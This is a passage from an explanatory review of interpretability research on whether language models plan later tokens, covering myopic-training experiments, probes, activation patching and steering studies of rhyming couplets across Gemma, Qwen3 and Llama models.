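The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a sequence and fell behind as the text grew longer. A 64-token sequence leaves little room for preparation that helps several paragraphs later, so the gap could be larger in longer texts.

The researchers then looked at eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that latent planning emerges as models get larger.

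However, Wu and colleagues started with Pythia models that had already gone through ordinary training, then trained them further, with or without the myopic restriction, on 10 million short sequences. Features learned through pre-caching may have survived the myopic training, which would make the gap too small. Or the myopic models may not have finished adapting, which would make it too large. Either effect could distort the trend if it varies with model size.

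### A third explanation

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated the myopic test and added another explanation, called circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, something it learns to compute for one position can also appear at positions where it has no use. For example, a model may track at every word whether a quotation is open, although this matters mainly where the quotation could end.

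They demonstrated this with sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten copies of whichever token had been most common (or a random mix if there was a tie). The running majority doesn't help to predict the random tokens, yet probes could find it there. The researchers blocked pre-caching with myopic training, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. The probes did worst with both blocked, and restoring either one improved the scores. A myopic model can therefore contain information that is useful only for later tokens, so a probe's success on such a model doesn't have to come from breadcrumbs.

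Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on simple children's stories and found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had. The models reached an average loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76. Such small models are unlikely to rely more on pre-caching than GPT-2 does, and differences between the two teams' methods may explain the larger gap. Rofin and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps, so the myopic models may have just learned more slowly.

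Rofin and colleagues also describe a stricter block on the gradient. In the version by Wu and colleagues, later losses still train the weights that extract information from earlier vectors. The stricter block stops the gradient after that extraction, so those weights can learn only from how each position extracts information from its own vector. This handicaps the model in ways unrelated to preparation.

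### Do prediction and preparation compete?

If one vector has to both help predict the next token and carry information for later ones, separating these functions should help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that takes two steps per token. The first step processes the token and stores vectors that all later positions can use. The second predicts the next token, and only nearby positions can use the result.

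Separating the two jobs lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But much of the gain came from the extra step. A control model that also took two steps, but used the second for both jobs, had a lower loss than the standard transformer by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separation therefore added about 0.02 at every size, with no sign that the competition between the jobs gets worse as models grow. Another control kept the vectors from both steps in memory. Its loss was higher than the separated model's by 0.008 at the smallest size and 0.021 at the largest, so whether the benefit of separation grows with size depends on which control is used.

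The value of 0.02 is close to the loss in current-token performance for Wu and colleagues' ordinary GPT-2, although the two experiments measure different things. Both results suggest that, on ordinary text, preparing for later tokens interferes little with predicting the current one. This would be expected if the same features mostly serve both purposes, but these models could also have capacity to spare.

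### Does next-token training already cover whole sequences?

Yan and colleagues based their expectation of planning on a mathematical result by Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives each whole response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The paper shows how to convert these scores into scores for single tokens:

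q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

Here s is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and r is the part of the response's score that belongs to y. V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of every possible continuation after y.

Suppose the possible answers to a question are "an astronomer", "a scientist" and "a stargazer", with exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1. If the whole score belongs to the noun, r is 0 for both articles. V is log 6 after "an" and log 4 after "a", so the correct probability of "an" is 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. The correct probability of an article therefore depends on the nouns that could follow, even though the model has yet to write one.

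Blondel and colleagues prove that both kinds of training have the same minimum loss and lead to the same probabilities if the models can represent any function. They use this result to answer critics who call next-token training short-sighted. They attribute failures to plan to the difficulty of reaching the minimum rather than to the objective.

The proof concerns only the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so it makes no prediction about activations. An enormous lookup table with the right probabilities would satisfy it. The proof also assumes unlimited capacity, which removes the reason to pre-cache. If each position could compute anything from the tokens before it, a myopic model would lose nothing by starting afresh at every position, and the myopia gap would be zero. Pre-caching helps real transformers because they can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

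The look-ahead in the formula also helps predict the next token. If a model represents "astronomer" in order to choose "an", that representation is what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb, even though it concerns a later word. Myopic training can therefore reward a model for computing information about later words.

### Why a good fit is expected either way

Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and circuit sharing all put information about later outputs into h_t, so an offset regression can fit well under any of them. The size of R² doesn't show which one is responsible.

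Rofin and colleagues tested which kind of information a linear probe relies on in Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. They removed one feature at a time at a single position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The ratio of the total change at later positions to the change in the next-token prediction is high for features that mainly matter later.

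Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps, similar to those in *Future Lens*, to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from the same kind of activations. At every distance, features with a higher ratio tended to be less aligned with the directions the maps used. The maps relied more on features that matter for the next token, and Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

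Offset regression gives good evidence about what linear maps can read, but weaker evidence about how much the model prepares. Features related to code and text structure were especially common at both extremes of the ratio. A feature that records an open bracket could affect many later predictions without indicating which token comes five places later, so it would do little to help a linear map predict that token. The ratio also describes a feature's effects in the finished model, which may not be why the feature developed during training.

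A more direct test would fit the same offset regression to an ordinary model and a myopic one. Both models would need to read the same human-written text, and the regression would predict later tokens in that text, because the two models would write different continuations. If held-out R² were about the same for both, the fit wouldn't depend on pre-caching. If it were clearly lower for the myopic model, pre-caching would probably explain the difference, unless the myopic model had just learned less about the language overall.

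## Does the model use what the regression reads?

To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the word "rabbit" in the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break. Claude then tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The words before the rhyme changed too, from "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads to a habit.

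Fitting a regression doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether the model uses the information the regression recovers. The model could instead be taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense with "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light". If removing "rabbit" changes the line, the model was relying on it. A change after injecting "green" shows that the model can write towards a word stored at the line break, but it may not normally store one there.

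Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that this evidence comes from a few examples and a closed model, so outside researchers can't reproduce it. They and others have since studied open-weight models, often with simpler interventions.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Ma and Rui did this with pairs of first lines that have similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the "fear" version and saved its vector at one position and layer. They then ran the "fright" version, replaced the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one, and let the model finish the second line. If the line ended in a rhyme for "fear", such as "appear", the saved vector had carried information about the rhyme.

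Steering adds a vector instead of replacing one. To steer from "-ain" to "-ick", Maar and colleagues averaged the activations over many first lines with each ending and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average h for "-ick" lines − average h for "-ain" lines)

They added s at a single position in a new first line. The rest of the vector is unchanged, so the line should keep its subject. The factor of 1.5 makes the change somewhat larger than the natural difference, which they found gave more consistent results.

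### The line break in fourteen models

Ma and Rui first trained linear probes to predict a couplet's rhyme word from the activations at the line break. Claude wrote the first lines and each model completed the couplets, with 1,000 used for training and another 200 for testing. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe at the first token of the second line. That token is closer to the rhyme word, so its probe should do better if accuracy depends mainly on distance, as it did in their control on general text.

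The line break's advantage in Gemma-3 grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest models. On this evidence alone, large models in all three families appear to prepare the rhyme at the line break.

Patching gave a different result. The table shows how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the vectors at one position in every layer. Each figure comes from 100 lines, 20 for each of five prompt pairs.

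| Model | Vectors replaced at the rhyme word | Vectors replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended heavily on the line break. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which every later position can attend to. The probes found real information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing it almost never changed the rhyme.

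Three of the Qwen3 models reached 7% at the line break, with a 95% interval of 3% to 14%. But a few lines could match the other rhyme by chance, and 20 lines from the same pair aren't independent. The result for Qwen3-0.6B is weak evidence either way, because replacing the rhyme word itself had no effect.

Ma and Rui also replaced vectors one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. Replacing the rhyme word's vector worked well in early layers, then abruptly stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacing the line break's vector began to have an effect, which peaked at 63% at layer 33. The 95% interval for that peak is 48% to 78%, and the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Attention seems to copy the rhyme to the line break at this depth, after which later positions read it mainly from there.

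They traced most of the copying to five attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each select separately which positions to read. They changed only the rhyme word and recorded these heads' outputs at the line break. When they inserted just those outputs into a normal run, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, about 90% of the peak effect. Replacing the outputs of single heads or of randomly chosen sets of heads had no measurable effect.

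Steering gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. It had no clear effect in the other two models.

This is strong evidence about where Gemma-3-27B gets the rhyme from, but weaker evidence that the model has chosen a word. The heads may copy only the sound of "fear", leaving the choice between "appear" and "near" until the end of the line. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme, so their measure can't distinguish choosing a word from copying a sound. The prompts they list also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment couldn't show whether the line break affects how that line begins.

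### Does steering the rhyme word change a plan?

Maar and colleagues steered 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme families, they used 85 first lines to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

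The overlapping results of the two studies therefore agree on which positions matter. But Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal from 1 billion parameters up, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the line break in one of 14 models. They disagree about what an effect at the last word means.

Changing the first line's last word from "pain" to "sick" would make any model that can rhyme end the second line differently, even if it improvised. Steering at that word may have much the same effect, by making the model process "pain" as a word that sounds like "sick". Steering typically worked in the lower layers, where the vector probably still mostly represents the word itself. If so, a changed rhyme shows that the second line's ending depends on the first rhyme word, which would also be true of an improvising model.

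The words leading up to the rhyme are therefore better evidence. Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. One line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". If a model chose its rhyme only on reaching the final word, the earlier words should not favor an "-ick" ending. In all 23 models, the completions fell in the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Completions of steered lines fell in the target rhyme family at a similar rate.

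Part of this effect could come from the poem's subject. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness might well suggest "light" even without a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first lines stay the same, but it may not remove it, since the steering vector is the average difference between "-ight" and "-ing" lines and could include meaning as well as sound. For example, when steered towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" prepare for "light", but a vector that made the model write about light could have the same effect as one that made it plan a rhyme.

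### What else has to change?

Hanna and Ameisen formally define these distinctions as two conditions. In forward planning, a representation causes a specific word or concept to appear more than one token later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the text leading up to that word or concept.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would satisfy the first condition, but it would satisfy the second only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

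Nainani and colleagues set a similar standard for single features. The feature must first encode a later token, the target, meaning that the target is among the tokens whose probability the feature most directly raises. The researchers then subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model rewrite the text. They call it planning only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target changes, and the target disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the target, they call it improvisation.

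By this standard, Gemma-2-2B improvised when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", because features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Of 60 tasks it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. A version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. They found planning features in many of these cases too, sometimes for the wrong token, so they suggest that tuning improves how the model selects plans more than it creates the ability to plan.

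### Articles and couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, networks that approximate each MLP with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

One task used the same kind of choice as the "An astronomer" example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The researchers found features for "accountant" at the word "is", and setting these to zero lowered the probability of "an". In cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five raised the probability of "an", but multiplying random features didn't help.

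The word "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" because the two often occur together. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. This made the effects much weaker. The model therefore seems to use the planned noun to activate other features, which then select the article.

This meets both conditions, but the plan covers only the next two tokens, and the information about the noun is still what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb. Interventions can show that a model uses the information, but not why training produced it.

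The result for rhymes was weaker. The researchers suppressed the features for a couplet's original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the larger one normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. The rest of the second line also changed by more than random sampling would explain. But the changed wording didn't suit the new rhyme any better, since the steered models were about as likely to end on that rhyme after the original wording.

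The features suggest that this is because the models prepare little for the rhyme during most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending cause the models to attend to the first line and retrieve its sound. Amplifying these features made models larger than 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two words early.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some signs of planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They then steered with such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The best result came from the 14-billion-parameter model, with about 10% of outputs being coherent, containing the target word and having wording adapted to it.

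### Why the studies disagree about Qwen3

Like Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues tested Qwen3 on couplets, but only Maar and colleagues found clear preparation for the rhyme. Differences between the tests could explain this. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line before the model completed the second. Even a slight hint in the wording could then raise the rate above chance, but so could a shared subject, so this test may overestimate planning. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer towards the new rhyme. The steering was already a strong cue and could have hidden a small contribution from the wording, so their test may underestimate planning.

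The studies also differ in how specific a plan has to be. Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that encodes a particular token, while Maar and colleagues look for a sound. A model with a plan for the sound "-ight", but not for a particular word such as "night" or "light", could pass the test for a sound and fail the test for a token. When Maar and colleagues steered towards one of these two words, its probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole rhyme family had a larger effect, which suggests that these models represent the sound more strongly than the word.

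Finally, an intervention can install a plan that the model would not have formed. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own result, saying that the information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B may affect the rhyme only when a researcher inserts it.

Without inserting anything into Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked all attention from later positions to the line break, to the last word of the first line, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one alone, but not when they blocked both. The second line led up to its rhyme best when they blocked neither. Both positions therefore seem to contribute when nothing is inserted, although neither is essential.

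In Gemma 2 9B, they also found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It tended to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no further rhyme is needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks. These observations, made without altering the activations, match the steering results for both models.

### Moving h_t along the fitted direction

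An offset regression supplies a direction to test. Its prediction is w_k · h_t + b_k, so adding a multiple of w_k to h_t changes the prediction by a known amount. To raise it by δ, the researcher sets

h′_t = h_t + δ · w_k / ‖w_k‖²

where ‖w_k‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are only two weights, 3 and 4, whose squares add up to 25. To raise a predicted height by 10 cm, the researcher adds 1.2 to the first number in the vector and 1.6 to the second, since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10.

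The model then continues the list, and the researcher measures how much the height at t+k changes, averaged over many lists. If the height rises by about 10 cm, the output depends on this direction as strongly as the regression implies. If it doesn't change, the fit hasn't located a plan that the model uses there, however high its R² is. Edits along random directions of the same length show how much change to expect from the disturbance alone. The edit must come before the final layer, because later positions can't access that layer's output.

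If the height does move, autocorrelation could still explain it. Suppose the edit raises the next height by 10 cm, and four-fifths of each deviation carries over to the height after it. The third upcoming height will then rise by 6.4 cm, even if h_t contains nothing about it. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the run with the first two heights fixed at their original values. If the third height still rises, the change reached it through the activations rather than through the text.

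To test for a plan in ordinary prose, the researcher needs both kinds of run. In the first, the model writes freely, and the researcher checks whether its intermediate words prepare for the new ending. In the second, the researcher forces the original words and checks whether the ending still changes, which would show that the information can affect the ending without changing the words before it.

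Maar and colleagues tried a version of this with a classifier, a probe trained to identify rhyme families. They steered Gemma 2 9B at the line break along the difference between the probe's weights for two families. Completions of a couplet about a house of "reddish brick" then ended in words such as "core", "yore" and "lore". They give no success rate, but their examples show that a direction fitted for prediction can sometimes control the output.

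In another case, a probe predicted the model's choice from activations that seem to have had little effect on that choice. Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which a probe at the end of the prompt predicts which animal a story will introduce. In Llama-3-8B, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that position, at every layer, with those from a story that led to a different animal. In all the models they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept their original one.

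### When an edit misses a plan or creates an effect

Moving h_t along w_k can fail because w_k is the wrong direction. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value, and the model uses only the second. LASSO may give all the weight to the first. An edit along w_k then has no effect, even though the model uses the information. Ridge would split the weight equally between them, so the edit would move both coordinates and have roughly its full effect. Patching avoids this problem because it replaces the whole vector. In the animal experiment, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the whole vector at every layer, so the choice of direction or layer can't explain the weak effect.

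Even patching tests only the positions that the researcher replaces. The models in the animal experiment could still attend to the story's opening sentence and use it to choose an animal. The result is therefore evidence against a plan stored at the end of the prompt, but not against one stored elsewhere.

Backup routes affect removal more than replacement. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the vectors at the line break changed the rhyme in 67% of lines, but the model could still rhyme when attention to the line break was blocked. The blocking result alone would suggest that the position doesn't matter. After a removal, the model can still get the rhyme from the first line, whereas a replacement gives it a conflicting rhyme. Backup routes can still weaken the effect of replacement or steering. Maar and colleagues suspect that this is why steering worked less well at the line break than at the last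 word.

Large edits can also damage the model. When Nainani and colleagues strongly suppressed a feature for an opening bracket, Gemma-2-2B stopped writing code and repeated "the". The later token had disappeared and the text before it had changed, so an automatic check would have counted this as planning. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say" and exclude them. Strong edits in the other direction can make the model produce a target word where it doesn't fit, as happened in some of Hanna and Ameisen's steered stories.

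Ma and Rui checked for damage by replacing the rhyme word's vector with zeros or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements produced the other prompt's rhyme at most occasionally, so damage alone doesn't explain their results at that position. For an offset regression, a researcher can also try several values of δ, starting with changes no larger than the normal differences between texts. If the output moves in proportion to δ and the text remains fluent, damage is an unlikely explanation.
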